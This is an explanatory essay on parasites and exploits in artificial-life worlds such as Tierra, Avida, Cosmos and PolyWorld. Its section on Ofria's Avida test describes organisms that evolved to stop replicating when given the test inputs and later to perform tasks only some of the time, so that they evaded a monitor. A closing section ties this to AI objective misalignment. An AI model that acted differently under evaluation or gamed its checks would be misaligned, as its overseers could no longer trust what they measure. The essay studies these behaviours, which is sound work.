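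Stringmol's parasites are easier to define than Tierra's. A string P is a parasite of a string R if R copies P but P does not copy R, whichever of them starts. The definition applies to a pair of strings, so a parasite of one replicator may not be a parasite of another.

In earlier versions, any string could meet any other, and faster-copying parasites soon drove the populations to extinction. Hickinbotham and colleagues therefore put the strings on a grid of 12,500 cells and let each react only with its immediate neighbours. They began each run with 100 copies of a hand-written replicator 65 instructions long. Short parasites arose almost at once, and 12 of the 20 runs died out before two million time steps. In the eight that survived, replicators spread into empty space in waves, and parasites followed and overran them from behind.

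The surviving replicators first grew shorter, but in the second half of most runs both their length and their copying time increased. The populations still grew, because parasites took up less of the copying. One run, followed in detail, shows how this happened.

By 600,000 steps, the most common replicator copied its own code over itself before it copied its partner. This "self-scan" leaves the program unchanged, apart from occasional mutations, but it reduces the advantage of short parasites. The time it takes depends on the length of the replicator, not on the length of the string it copies, so a parasite that sheds instructions still has to wait for it. The reported reaction times suggest a limited effect. Near the start of the run, one replicator took 230 steps to copy its own kind and 188 to copy a parasite. At 600,000 steps, the times were 183 and 129, which is a larger advantage for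 the parasite. The strings had also changed in other ways by then, so the self-scan probably only kept the gap from widening further.

A more selective defence had appeared by 680,000 steps. Partway through its program, the replicator handed control to its partner and reached its copying loop only if the partner's code handed control back. Another copy of the replicator would do this, but a short parasite lacked the necessary instruction. The parasite also stayed bound in a reaction that produced nothing, so it could not exploit other replicators. This defence slowed copying, and a replicator now needed 262 steps to copy its own kind.

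Parasites soon got past the check. They were damaged offspring of the latest replicators, so they inherited the instruction that the check required. In Tierra, by contrast, the successful parasite descended from older parasites. The replicators evolved more checks in response, each of which made more of their code necessary for copying. In effect, they were moving towards the fully protected replicator that Koonin and colleagues imagined. At 1.5 million steps, a string had to pass two further checks, and any string that could pass them all was almost as long as a replicator. At that point, only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic.

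With few parasites left, the checks did replicators more harm than good. Replicators lost some of them and became shorter, and by two million steps parasites were spreading again. Koonin and colleagues had predicted this instability, although the evidence here comes from one closely studied run. Slower copying was a more general pattern. In all the runs they analysed, Hickinbotham and colleagues found the self-scan, some form of handing control to the partner, and a change in binding that made parasites stick to one another.

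### Soups with no designed replicator

Stringmol, like Tierra, began with a hand-written replicator. The random-program soups did not, so they can show whether parasites also appear when copying arises by itself. In the main experiment of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, pairs of strings run as a single program. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers, change a value, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or form a loop.

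Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced how copying began by labelling each of the eight million bytes in one soup and following where they went. A replicator appeared after about 2,350 rounds, pieced together from bytes that earlier interactions had moved around. Zero bytes then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators replaced the first. In another example, the replicator copied itself backwards, but its code read the same in both directions, so the reversed copy still worked.

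They then ran different versions of the experiment a thousand times each to test where replicators come from. When runs stopped after 128 rounds, replicators took over in only 3 of the 1,000, so few can have been present in the initial random strings. When the researchers added one hand-written replicator, replicators took over in 22 per cent of runs, which means that most lone replicators disappear before they can spread. With fixed pairings and no mutation, replicators took over in about half of the full-length runs. Other languages gave similar results. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte could copy itself onto the neighbouring string, and nearly every run had replicators within 1,000 rounds. With the instructions of the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s, replicators first used the chip's stack for copying and later used its instruction for moving whole blocks of memory.

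Cicala and colleagues built on the Z80 version. They used 524,288 programs of 32 bytes, divided among 32 grids, each with its own polynomial to solve. Programs usually interacted with a neighbour, but in 5 per cent of cases the partner could be any program in the population. In each round, one program in 64 had a random byte replaced. The early replicators filled the whole program with repeated pairs of instructions, one loading two bytes and the other pushing them into the partner's memory. They were replaced by compact replicators that used the block-copy instruction.

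The compact type still took over when the researchers ran 100 soups without the polynomial test, and so without an objective. When they disabled the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, except for one that copies a single byte, programs evolved a loop around that instruction. The loop took over reliably when there was a test, but without one it had not fully taken over after ten million rounds.

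Neither paper reports parasites. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use the word only when describing Tierra, though they do report competing replicators and groups that seem to support one another. Cicala and colleagues say they did not systematically study the mixing of genetic material between programs, so they could have missed a small number of programs that depend on others for copying. A large number is unlikely, because their count of programs containing known copying instructions was close to the size of the whole population. That count would exclude programs that had discarded their copiers, though it could include programs with damaged ones.

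The design of the soups probably explains this absence, though neither team tested it. All programs have the same length, so a parasite cannot gain by being shorter. More importantly, a program can write a copy only over its partner. A Tierran parasite puts its offspring in newly allocated memory, which leaves the host intact. A soup program that borrowed its partner's copying code would have to overwrite that code while it was still running. It would often break the copier before finishing, and if it did finish, it would have destroyed its host. Programs therefore have little chance to use another program's copying code repeatedly.

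### Worlds where copying does not start

Some programming languages do not give rise to replicators, so parasites have nothing to exploit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found this in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. Soups that started from random bytes remained almost completely random after billions of executions. Replicators are possible in SUBLEQ, and when the researchers placed one in a soup, its copies often took over quickly. But the shortest one they could write took up 60 bytes, or 25 in a variant of the language. They suspect that even the shortest replicator is too long to arise by chance, and that nothing in the language makes intermediate steps more common.

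A more extreme case is a world that can run any program but cannot support replication. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) constructs one as a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same rule based on their neighbours' states. Small moving "heads" read and write the cells and can carry out any computation. Each head marks the cells it leaves, and a head stops when it enters cells marked by another. The paper proves that no active pattern in this world can produce an unlimited number of working copies.

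The barrier that stops one head from using another's territory also stops a pattern from building offspring that work beside it. Tierra's membrane is looser because it blocks only writing.

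## What happened when designers changed the rules to stop or allow parasites?

A Tierran parasite has to find a host's copying code, run it, and reproduce fast enough to make up for depending on a neighbour. Ray's simulator has settings that affect each of these steps. Two later worlds, Avida and Cosmos, prevented organisms from accessing one another's code by default. Researchers then made parasitism possible in Avida, and the designer of Cosmos removed its restriction to see whether parasites would evolve.

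### How far a parasite can reach

The template search limit determines how many hosts a parasite can reach. A full soup has about 375 ancestors in 60,000 instructions, or one every 160. A search of 400 instructions each way, the upper end of Ray's usual range, passes about five of them. For his longest runs, Ray raised the limit to 10,000 so that very large organisms could evolve if size brought some advantage. A search at that limit covers a third of the soup and passes about 125 organisms of the ancestor's size.

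A short search limit protects hosts when they are rare, because most parasites then find no host code to call. With a limit of 10,000, parasites would fail to find hosts only when hosts were very scarce, so they could probably push host numbers much lower. Ray did not test this. He studied the ecology in detail only in soups that favoured small organisms, and his long runs used both a different search limit and a different way of dividing processor time.

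When the limit on parasites' reach is a multiple of the average genome length, parasites shorten their own reach by lowering that average. According to *Tierra Simulator V5.0* (Ray, 1998), the manual for a later version of the program, the simulator updates such a limit every million instructions. At the usual multiple of five, the limit falls from 400 to about 310 when half the adults are 45-instruction parasites, which is too small a change to be much of a defence.

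### How long each turn lasts

The division of processor time probably mattered more. Each turn is proportional to genome length, L, raised to the slicer power, p, so an organism that needs C instructions to reproduce takes a number of turns proportional to C/Lᵖ. The ancestor has L = 80 and C = 813, and the parasite 0045aaa has L = 45 and C of about 463. The parasite's speed relative to its host is then:

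(45/80)ᵖ × 813/463

When p is 0, all turns are equally long and the parasite reproduces 1.76 times as fast as its host. The ratio falls to 1.32 when p is 0.5 and to 0.99 when p is 1, the setting Ray called size-neutral. At that setting the parasite is no faster than its host but still needs a host to reproduce. When p is 1.5, it reproduces a quarter slower than its host.

The formula suggests why parasites were so common when all turns were the same length. Ray reported that communities under selection for small size generally contained large numbers of them. The formula does not prove that parasites disappear when p is 1, because their offspring still take up less memory, which is an advantage in a crowded soup.

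The sample settings in the manual create these conditions. Each turn lasts a random number of instructions from 0 to 50, whatever the organism's length, and the starting population is two ancestors with a parasite between them. Parasites also arise without this help. In a 1995 run logged in the manual, which began with a single organism, the simulator recorded the parasite 0045aaa as a successful genotype after about four million instructions. Another sample display, from a running soup, shows 416 adults between 34 and 40 instructions long and 127 between 70 and 78. The shorter ones are probably mostly parasites, although the display gives only lengths.

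### The protection Ray left off

Tierra also has a more direct way to shut parasites out. The experimenter can separately forbid reading, writing or executing in an organism's own memory, in another organism's memory, and in free memory. The standard settings forbid only writing to another organism's memory. Forbidding execution there as well would stop a parasite from running a living host's copy procedure.

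Even then, a parasite could keep using a dead host's code, which remains in free memory until something overwrites it. The standard settings place no restriction on free memory, so to prevent this the experimenter would have to forbid execution there too.

Ray distributed Tierra with only write protection compiled in, explaining that each kind of protection uses processor time and that write protection was the only one people were likely to want. The standard version therefore allows parasites, even though the means to block them exists.

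Ray did restrict other behaviour. Certain mutants produced large numbers of tiny or empty offspring, so the simulator rejects a division if the offspring is too short or the parent has copied too few instructions. The sample settings require the offspring to have at least 12 instructions and the parent to have copied a number of instructions equal to at least 70 per cent of its own length. A parent can still satisfy the copying rule by copying every instruction to the same place. Another rule limits how much memory an organism can request, because a mutant that requested the whole soup would cause the reaper to kill most of the population. None of these rules stops an established parasite, which copies its whole genome into a block of the right size.

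### What grew in the long runs

Ray's longest runs lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions, with p set to 1 and the search limit at 10,000. Genomes 80 to 89 instructions long dominated at first, for 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions depending on the run. Then, within one or two million instructions, genomes about 400 to 800 instructions long became dominant.

In these communities, one or two lengths would dominate for a long period, and then for an interval none would. In the most chaotic intervals, many organisms could reproduce but none had offspring of its own length. Ray compared the pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the theory of Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould that long periods of little change in the fossil record alternate with short bursts of rapid change.

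Two of the communities died out, both shortly after the dominant genomes had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had kept the mutation rate constant. With one error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, an 80-instruction genome averages 0.03 to 0.08 errors per copy, while a 1,400-instruction genome averages 0.6 to 1.4, so many of its offspring contain errors. Ray suggested that the genomes might have "melted". The later version of Tierra sets the mutation rate by generation instead. In its sample settings, about one organism in eight has a copying error per generation, which should remove the extra danger to long genomes.

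When Ray set p above 1 to favour large organisms, genomes usually grew steadily until they levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions. In one run they passed 23,000 instructions with no sign of levelling off.

The runs cannot show whether genomes grew because parasites no longer had an advantage in speed. Ray did not work out what the longer genomes were doing or report how parasites fared in those soups. With p at 1, a longer genome also no longer put an organism at a disadvantage in processor time, and that alone could have let genomes grow.

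### Twenty kinds of host and one parasite

Ray also tested how a parasite affects the variety of its hosts. He filled a soup with hosts of 20 different lengths and let it run for 30 million instructions, after which only the eight shortest lengths remained. He then set up the same community again and added the parasite 0045aaa. After about 35 million instructions, 15 host lengths remained, along with the parasite.

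Ray ran his ecological experiments without mutation, so the additional lengths had survived from the start. The difference in run length does not obviously explain the result, because the hosts with the parasite had slightly longer to eliminate one another. But Tierra measures time in executed instructions, and parasites use some of these, so the hosts with the parasite may have gone through fewer generations. That would also let more lengths survive.

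Ray saw the result as a keystone effect. Ecologists call a species a keystone if many others depend on it, such as a predator that eats the strongest competitor and so leaves room for weaker ones. It is unclear how this would work in Tierra, where a parasite harms its host only by taking up memory. Long hosts would benefit only if the parasite burdened short ones more, and Ray did not explain why it would.

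Chance could also have produced the difference, since Ray described only one run of each kind. In his doctoral thesis, *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (1999), Taylor measured how much chance matters in his own world, Cosmos. He made 19 runs that differed only in the random number seed. Each run differed significantly from at least a third of the others on several measures, so Taylor decided to repeat every later experiment at least nine times. Ray's comparison therefore suggests that parasites can preserve variety, but it is weak evidence that they usually do.

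### Avida's private memory and its rewards

Avida prevents the parasitism seen in Tierra by giving each organism its own private memory. By default, an organism cannot read, write or run code anywhere else. If it loses part of its copying code, it can search for the missing part only in its own genome. The error that produced the Tierran parasite 0045aaa would therefore leave an Avida organism unable to reproduce.

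The organisms live on a two-dimensional grid whose edges join up, and each competes directly only with those nearby. Taylor explains that Adami and Brown introduced the grid to solve a different problem. In Tierra, any organism can affect any other, so a successful type soon takes over the soup and evolution settles too early on one solution. On a grid, a successful type spreads more slowly, and regions can remain different from one another. An organism's position on the grid is unrelated to the memory addresses its program uses, so having a neighbour does not give it access to the neighbour's code.

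Avida also shares out processor time differently, giving each organism time in proportion to a number called its merit. The basic merit usually rises with genome length, much like Tierra's size-neutral setting. An organism can raise its merit further by reading numbers from its surroundings and outputting the result of a rewarded logical operation on them.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, rewarded organisms for performing nine logic operations. The two simplest each doubled an organism's merit. The hardest, EQU, which checks whether two strings of bits agree at each position, multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of 50 when the researchers rewarded only EQU.

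The experimenter chooses these rewards, so Avida is only partly free of a scored objective. The EQU experiment shows how strongly that choice affects what evolves.

### Putting parasites into Avida

Ofria's group later added parasites to Avida deliberately. Unlike Tierra's parasites, which have their own processors and use their hosts' code, these have their own copying code but no processor. Each runs inside a host on part of the host's processor time, copies itself there, and tries to place the copy in another host. The experimenter can set the share of processor time the parasite takes, and so how much it harms the host.

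Whether a parasite can infect a host depends on the logical operations each performs. In the version that *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes, infection is possible if they share at least one operation. A host can become resistant by switching to operations the parasite does not perform, and the parasite can regain access by evolving one of the new operations. The designers wrote the infection mechanism, the condition for using it and the first parasite, so none of this depends on a flaw in the rules.

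Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011), in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity in Digital Organisms*, reported that coevolution with parasites created and preserved diversity among hosts. This agrees with Ray's result, although the parasites work quite differently. A Tierran parasite can use nearly any host that has the right template. An Avida parasite can infect only hosts that share an operation with it, so it mainly harms the host types its population has adapted to. Rarer types can escape, which helps preserve diversity.

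*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) reports that hosts that evolved with parasites came to perform much more complex operations than hosts that evolved without them. The researchers attributed this to a kind of genetic memory in the parasite population. As parasites adapted to new hosts, some kept the ability to infect older types, so hosts could not escape for long by returning to simple operations their ancestors had used and had to evolve more complex ones. The feedback between the numbers of hosts and parasites was important to this process. The researchers also found that the hosts' genomes had become more evolvable, meaning that mutations more readily changed which operations a host performed.

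These results are better evidence than Ray's that parasites can benefit a world, because the researchers compared coevolving populations directly with hosts evolving alone. But the benefit depends heavily on the infection rule. The rule let hosts escape parasites through the logical operations they performed, which the researchers also used to measure complexity. Parasites therefore pushed hosts towards harder operations on a list that people had written. If infection had depended on something unrelated, such as a matching label, hosts could have escaped without getting better at logic.

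### Cosmos and the way in that no parasite used

Taylor's Cosmos resembles Tierra but keeps organisms more separate. Its programs live on a grid, usually 40 squares by 40, and the standard ancestor is 58 instructions long. Taylor modelled Cosmos on biological cells, which cannot read one another's genes directly, so a program can directly read and run only its own code. It builds its offspring inside its own memory before releasing it whole. Programs can also send messages, which the recipient may run as code. Taylor expected that if these messages proved harmful, programs would evolve ways to refuse them.

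In one experiment, Taylor let programs read their neighbours' code through the machinery that receives messages. When a program looked for a section of code to run, the simulator searched all the neighbours' genomes before the program's own. He ran this version nine times, and no parasites evolved.

In the nine runs where programs could read their neighbours, those with the ancestral genome produced an average of 0.277 unfaithful offspring each, compared with 0.010 in the nine runs where they could not. They produced about one faithful offspring each in both cases, so the share of faulty offspring rose from about one in a hundred to about one in five. In eight of the runs with reading, the population soon settled at around 400 long programs that did not improve. In the other, it shrank early on to a single program, which survived until the end.

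Taylor had not expected parasites in Cosmos, because no single mutation turns its ancestor into one and he judged the mechanism for reading neighbours too complicated for evolution to exploit. In Tierra, one flipped bit turns a descendant of the ancestor into a working parasite. For parasites to evolve, then, programs need access to their neighbours' code, and the ancestor must also be only a few mutations away from a program that benefits from that access. Taylor concluded that seemingly minor design features can decide what evolves, and that researchers should be careful about generalising from any one of these worlds.

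In both Tierra and Cosmos, open code seems to make copying less accurate. In Tierra, the parasites' inaccurate copying could keep evolution going without mutation, while in Cosmos the extra errors only made it harder for successful programs to spread. Closing off organisms' code therefore protects copying but may also remove a source of variation. Which effect matters more seems to depend on how well the language tolerates rearranged code, but neither researcher tested that directly.

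### Exploitation without shared code

Cosmos kept programs out of one another's code, but they still exploited one another. A program collects energy from the grid, uses one unit for each instruction it runs, and dies when its store falls too low. Under the standard settings, a program that finds too little energy in its own square takes the rest from programs in the same square or the eight around it.

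Taylor thought this might lead to a contest between attackers and defenders, but many runs stagnated. Programs gained extra instructions for collecting energy, and the standard settings gave longer programs longer turns, so long programs could collect more. Once they reached about 100 to 200 instructions, they took so much energy from their neighbours that the neighbours died. Even a program with a useful improvement could no longer spread, because its offspring usually died before reproducing.

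These programs harmed their neighbours more than a Tierran parasite does, because they took the energy the neighbours needed to stay alive. They could reproduce alone, so they were not parasites in the usual sense, but they prevented further evolution more effectively than Tierra's first parasites, which left their hosts able to recover.

Taylor then changed the rule so that programs could collect energy only from the environment. Many more programs could coexist, and in some runs the population repeatedly reached the limit of 2,500, when the simulator killed a tenth of it. Long programs still appeared in five of the nine runs, but successful types could continue to spread in those runs, more slowly than before. In one of the five, programs later lost redundant instructions from their copying loops and began to reproduce faster.

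Taylor also found he could prevent the stagnation without forbidding theft if he gave programs equal turns regardless of program length. Equal turns helped parasites in Tierra because they favoured short genomes, but in Cosmos they took away the extra processor time that had let long programs drain their neighbours.

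## How have digital organisms exploited flaws in their worlds?

Long programs in Cosmos drained their neighbours, and Tierra's parasites ran their neighbours' code. Some organisms have instead exploited the designer's oversights in the rules or code of the world itself.

These exploits have three sources. Sometimes organisms use a feature that the designer included on purpose in a way that nobody planned. Sometimes an activity that should use energy, memory or time uses none. And sometimes a programming error makes the world behave in a way its author didn't intend. The source affects how hard an exploit is to fix. A programmer can correct an error without changing the design, and can add a rule that makes an activity use the resources it should. A feature that the designer wants is harder to deal with, because removing it also removes its intended function.

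### Old instructions, new uses

Tierra's ancestor finds its length by locating the templates at its beginning and end and subtracting one address from the other. Ray reports that organisms with no end template evolved in one run. They located the template at their beginning and another in the middle of the genome, subtracted to get half their length, and doubled the result.

Tierran programs can double a number with a single instruction, the left shift they use to build numbers. Shifting a binary number one place to the left doubles it, so 40 (101000) becomes 80 (1010000).

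Ray did not explain why this method succeeded, but it probably shortened the genome. If the end marker has four digits and the middle template already serves another purpose, the organism loses four instructions and gains one. The ancestor takes ten steps to copy each instruction, so removing three would save about 30 of the 813 steps in a replication, or nearly 4 per cent.

The method is also fragile, because the middle template must be exactly halfway through the organism. Suppose an organism has 80 instructions and its middle template is at 40. An extra instruction in the first half moves the template to 41, so the organism measures itself as 82 instructions long when it has 81, and it copies one instruction too many. An extra instruction in the second half leaves the template at 40, so the organism measures itself as 80 and its offspring lacks the last instruction. With a marker at the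 end, the organism would measure its length correctly as 81 in both cases.

The journalist Steven Levy (1992) describes a more elaborate case in *Artificial life*. After a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found that an organism called 72etq used a method programmers call unrolling the loop. The ancestor copies one instruction on each pass through its copy loop, and spends most of the pass counting, moving the addresses forward and jumping back. A loop that copies several instructions per pass does some of this work less often. Human programmers invented the technique, but Ray told Levy that the organism's version had a style "no human would use (unless very intoxicated)". Levy reports that the largest efficiency gain Ray saw was 5.75-fold. If this is relative to the ancestor, a replication would fall from 813 instructions to about 140.

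Neither discovery did any damage, and Ray was pleased with both. Other uses of a feature can hold a population back. Lehman and colleagues mention experiments in which the mutation rate could itself evolve. Selection turned mutation off, although researchers had commonly expected populations to settle on a rate that suited them and produce better results. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so parents that make fewer errors have more working offspring, and low mutation rates spread. But a population without mutations cannot produce improvements, and in the long run it did much worse.

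### How parasites shuffled genomes

Tierra lets organisms read any part of memory, and when its reaper kills an organism, the code stays in place. These two features probably allowed the inaccurate copying by which parasites moved pieces of code from one genome to another. Levy reports that when Ray switched off both background mutation and copying errors and started a soup with hosts and parasites, new variety still appeared. Levy compares the effect to crossover, the exchange of stretches of DNA between paired chromosomes in sexual reproduction.

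According to Levy, Ray attributed the new variety to parasites that tampered with their hosts' genomes. In his own paper, Ray suggested instead that parasites confused living code with dead or unfinished code. The paper's explanation fits Tierra's rules better, because write protection prevents a parasite from changing a living host.

Under the rules, an organism that has lost its end marker searches forward until it finds a matching template in the neighbouring code, living or dead. It then takes the distance to that template as its own length and copies everything in between, so its offspring contains a stretch of another genome. This is only a possible explanation, because Ray had not worked out what happened.

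The shuffling was probably not an exploit in the strict sense. A parasite that miscopies itself usually gains nothing, since most of its scrambled offspring presumably fail. But the shuffling produced larger changes than a flipped bit could, and it may have provided the seven new instructions in the parasite that got past resistant hosts.

### The organisms that stopped copying during a test

The best-known exploit in Avida arose when Charles Ofria, one of its creators, tried to stop organisms' replication rates from rising. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. They can perform rewarded tasks to replicate faster, or they can become robust, so that mutations harm them less. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone.

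Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, describe a test he added to Avida. Each time an organism mutated, the system paused and ran the mutant separately to measure how quickly it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. It kept the rest, including those that copied more slowly, because Ofria needed the harmful mutations for his study. He had in effect added a scored objective to Avida, but he used the score only to remove faster mutants.

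Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. Avida's organisms read numbers from their surroundings to perform rewarded tasks, and he had been supplying the same numbers in every test. He eventually found that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They seemed not to replicate in the test, so the system kept them. In the main population, they received other numbers and replicated faster than their ancestors.

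An organism can do this without knowing that it is in a test. Suppose a mutation makes a program stop whenever it reads one particular number. That number rarely comes up in the main population, so the mutation has almost no effect there. In the test, the program's replication rate falls to zero, and the system does not delete programs for that. From then on, any descendant with a mutation that speeds up replication also stops in the test, so the system keeps it. Lehman and colleagues do not give the order of events, but this order would explain why the rates stayed level for a while before they rose.

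Ofria then gave the test random inputs with the same distribution as those in the main population, so organisms could no longer tell when they were being tested. This helped, but rates continued to rise because organisms now used the random inputs to perform the tasks only some of the time.

An organism that performs a task with probability q shows its higher speed in the test with probability q, so it passes with probability 1 − q. For example, an organism that performs the task half the time passes half its tests, and one that always performs it fails every test.

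Losing half the mutants seems a high price, but only mutants take the test. Let u be the share of offspring that carry a mutation, and let s be how many times faster an organism replicates when it performs the task. Compared with an organism that never performs it, the number of surviving offspring is multiplied by about:

(1 − uq) × (1 + q(s − 1))

The first factor is the share of offspring that survive testing, and the second is the average gain in speed. Suppose q is one half, so the organism performs the task half the time, and the task doubles its speed, as the simplest tasks did in the experiments on complex features. If half of all offspring carry mutations, the product is 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, and the organism spreads. If every offspring carries a mutation, the product is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the organism dies out. It breaks even when two-thirds of offspring are mutants. If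 the task more than triples its speed, the organism spreads even when the system tests every offspring. These figures assume that the mutations are otherwise harmless and that the system compares each mutant with a parent it has recorded as slow. Ofria's actual rates may have been quite different, but the calculation shows how a strategy that fails half its tests can still spread.

His final solution was to drop the separate test. He instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and, during the run, deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms had been able to hide their speed because the test was separate from the rest of their lives. Under the new method, an organism that performed the task half the time would be detected as soon as doing so sped up its replication.

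In this case the organisms exploited features that Avida needed. Ofria could not stop them from reading numbers or acting on what they read, because the rewarded tasks consist of exactly that. The first version of the test also mistakenly used repeated inputs, but correcting this did not solve the problem, so he had to change what he measured.

Lehman and colleagues also describe a similar flaw, with a simpler fix, in an experiment with evolving neural networks. The networks were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. But the researchers always alternated food and poison, and the networks evolved to reverse whatever they had last been rewarded for, hardly using their senses. Randomising the order ended this, because the next object could no longer be predicted from the previous one. Randomness also made the test in Avida unpredictable, but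 there it gave the organisms a way to vary their own behaviour.

### The research behind the test

Lehman and colleagues connect Ofria's experiment with research published in *Nature* in July 2001. A Caltech news release explains the main idea, which the researchers called "survival of the flattest". A fast replicator may sit on a "high and narrow peak", where nearly any mutation makes it much worse. A slower replicator may be on flatter ground, where mutations matter less. If mutations are frequent enough, the slower replicator outcompetes the faster one.

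A genotype that copies itself faster than its rival can still leave fewer working offspring if it loses more of them to mutation. In a hypothetical example, one genotype makes 1.5 copies in the time its rival makes one. If mutation ruins half of the faster genotype's copies and a fifth of the rival's, the faster one leaves 0.75 working offspring in that time and the rival leaves 0.8.

The published experiment separated replication speed from robustness to mutation without deleting anything. The researchers evolved 40 pairs of populations. Each pair shared an ancestor, but one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made the genotypes in these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower one won in every pair once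 the rate was high enough.

The test-evasion episode's place in this research is less certain. An earlier account in the magazine Discover (2005) says that Ofria wanted to see what would happen if he stopped digital organisms from adapting. It dates the episode to "not long ago", which would be late for a paper published four years before. In both accounts, he tested every mutant and deleted the improved ones. Neither gives replication rates or says how many populations evaded the test, so the episode is good evidence that organisms can evade such a test but doesn't show how often they do.

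### Children as food

The usual explanation for an exploit in the artificial world PolyWorld is a missing penalty. Larry Yaeger, who worked at Apple Computer, presented PolyWorld in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*. He gave its organisms simulated bodies, vision and neural networks that could learn. They have to find energy, and they reproduce by mating.

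An account published by the arts festival Ars Electronica (1993) describes two kinds of organism that kept evolving. One kind, the "frenetic joggers", ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and to mate. Conditions in their world were easy enough that they could survive and reproduce by bumping into food and each other, so they hardly needed the vision Yaeger had given them.

The other kind, the "indolent cannibals", hardly moved. According to the account, they stayed so close to their parents and offspring that their world shrank almost to a single point. Everything they needed was within reach, including mates and other organisms to eat.

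As people usually tell the story, this worked because giving birth cost the parents no energy. A newborn arrived with energy that nobody had paid for, and its relatives could eat it or keep it as a mate to produce more young. The energy budget shows why such a rule would favour staying at home. If a child starts life with energy E, its parents pay c for the birth, and eating the child returns a fraction f of its energy, each child yields:

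fE − c

When parents lose no energy at birth (c = 0), eating the child yields a net gain however little of its energy its relatives recover. Taking a small amount of energy from the parents does not solve the problem. If they give up half of the child's starting energy E, they still gain by eating the child whenever they recover more than half of E. The gain is certain to disappear only if the parents supply all of E, so that breeding moves energy around without creating any. Parents could then gain only from food the child had eaten since birth.

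Such a change would end the free supply of energy without forbidding cannibalism. An organism could still eat a relative that had died, but a group could no longer live only on its own young. Banning cannibalism instead would leave the free energy in place, and some other behaviour would probably come to depend on it.

Tierra also had no penalty for large memory requests, so a single instruction could claim the whole soup until Ray limited their size. Unlike PolyWorld's exploit, this mainly harmed other organisms and did not necessarily benefit the one that made the request.

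### Errors in the code

Avida's organisms once evolved a way to double their genomes through a weakness in their hand-written ancestor. Lehman and colleagues report that reviewers of a paper on sexual reproduction noticed that some of the data fell into two groups. The researchers then found that some populations had genomes close to the ancestor's 50 instructions, while others had genomes about twice as long.

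The ancestor's copy loop copies one instruction on each pass and then checks whether it was the last one in the genome. A mutation can insert a second copy instruction, so the loop copies two instructions between checks. If the genome has an even number of instructions, such as 50, a check still comes at the end and the loop stops in the right place. If it has 51, the checks come after 50 and 52, so the program misses the end and starts copying the genome again. It stops after 102 instructions, when a check finally coincides with the end, and the offspring has two complete copies of the genome. Since 102 is even, the same loop copies the doubled genome correctly, and the new length can persist.

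The second copy instruction probably spread because it made copying faster, since the loop then ran only one check for every two instructions copied. The ancestor's code was correct as written, but its check relied on the loop copying one instruction at a time, and nobody had considered what would happen if a mutation changed that. Genomes also sometimes double in nature, so the accident made Avida more lifelike.

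Some digital organisms have exploited errors in simulated physics. Karl Sims's simulations used scores to choose which creatures to breed, but the flaws were in the physics. His simulator calculated motion in short steps and treated speeds and forces as constant within each step. This is accurate enough for slow movements, but errors build up when something moves quickly. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which turned these errors into free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims's jumping creatures exploited an error in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way.

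Nick Cheney and colleagues met a related problem with soft-bodied robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which were assumed to be more stable. Robots with only a few cells evolved, and their time steps were so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells upwards, and the robots used the repeated pushes to vibrate across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size, and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

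Organisms gain free energy in all of these physics cases, as they do in the usual account of PolyWorld, but PolyWorld differs in what the designer intended. A rule that lets organisms give birth without using energy can work exactly as written, and the designer has to decide how much energy birth should take. Sims already knew how his physics should work, since twitching brings no such gain in real water. After he fixed the errors, his creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

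## Is self-replication a hidden objective that organisms can game?

Ofria's organisms evaded a measurement that he had added to Avida. Tierra's parasites had no measurement to evade, unless copying counts as one. Every program still in the soup after a billion instructions descends from programs that got copied, so perhaps Tierra had an objective that Ray never wrote down. If so, a parasite might be gaming it, because it leaves copies without being able to make them on its own.

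### Natural selection as an optimiser

Comparisons between evolution and machine learning often assume that evolution has such an objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when training produces an AI system that pursues an objective of its own, and uses evolution as an illustration. According to the paper, evolution selects organisms, to a first approximation, for inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success at passing on genes through one's own offspring or those of relatives. Human brains evolved under this objective but have different aims, so a person may decide not to have children and so do badly by evolution's standard.

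Selection in Tierra does look like optimisation. To compare runs, Ray measured efficiency by genome length and by the number of instructions an organism executes to replicate. In soups that favoured small organisms, the shortest genomes had 22 instructions and replicated in 146 steps, while the ancestor's first replication took 839. This is the 5.75-fold gain that Levy reported. In runs that differed only in their random seed, genomes stopped shrinking at different lengths, including 27 and 30 instructions, and got no shorter however long the runs continued. Search algorithms similarly get stuck when no small change improves their current solution.

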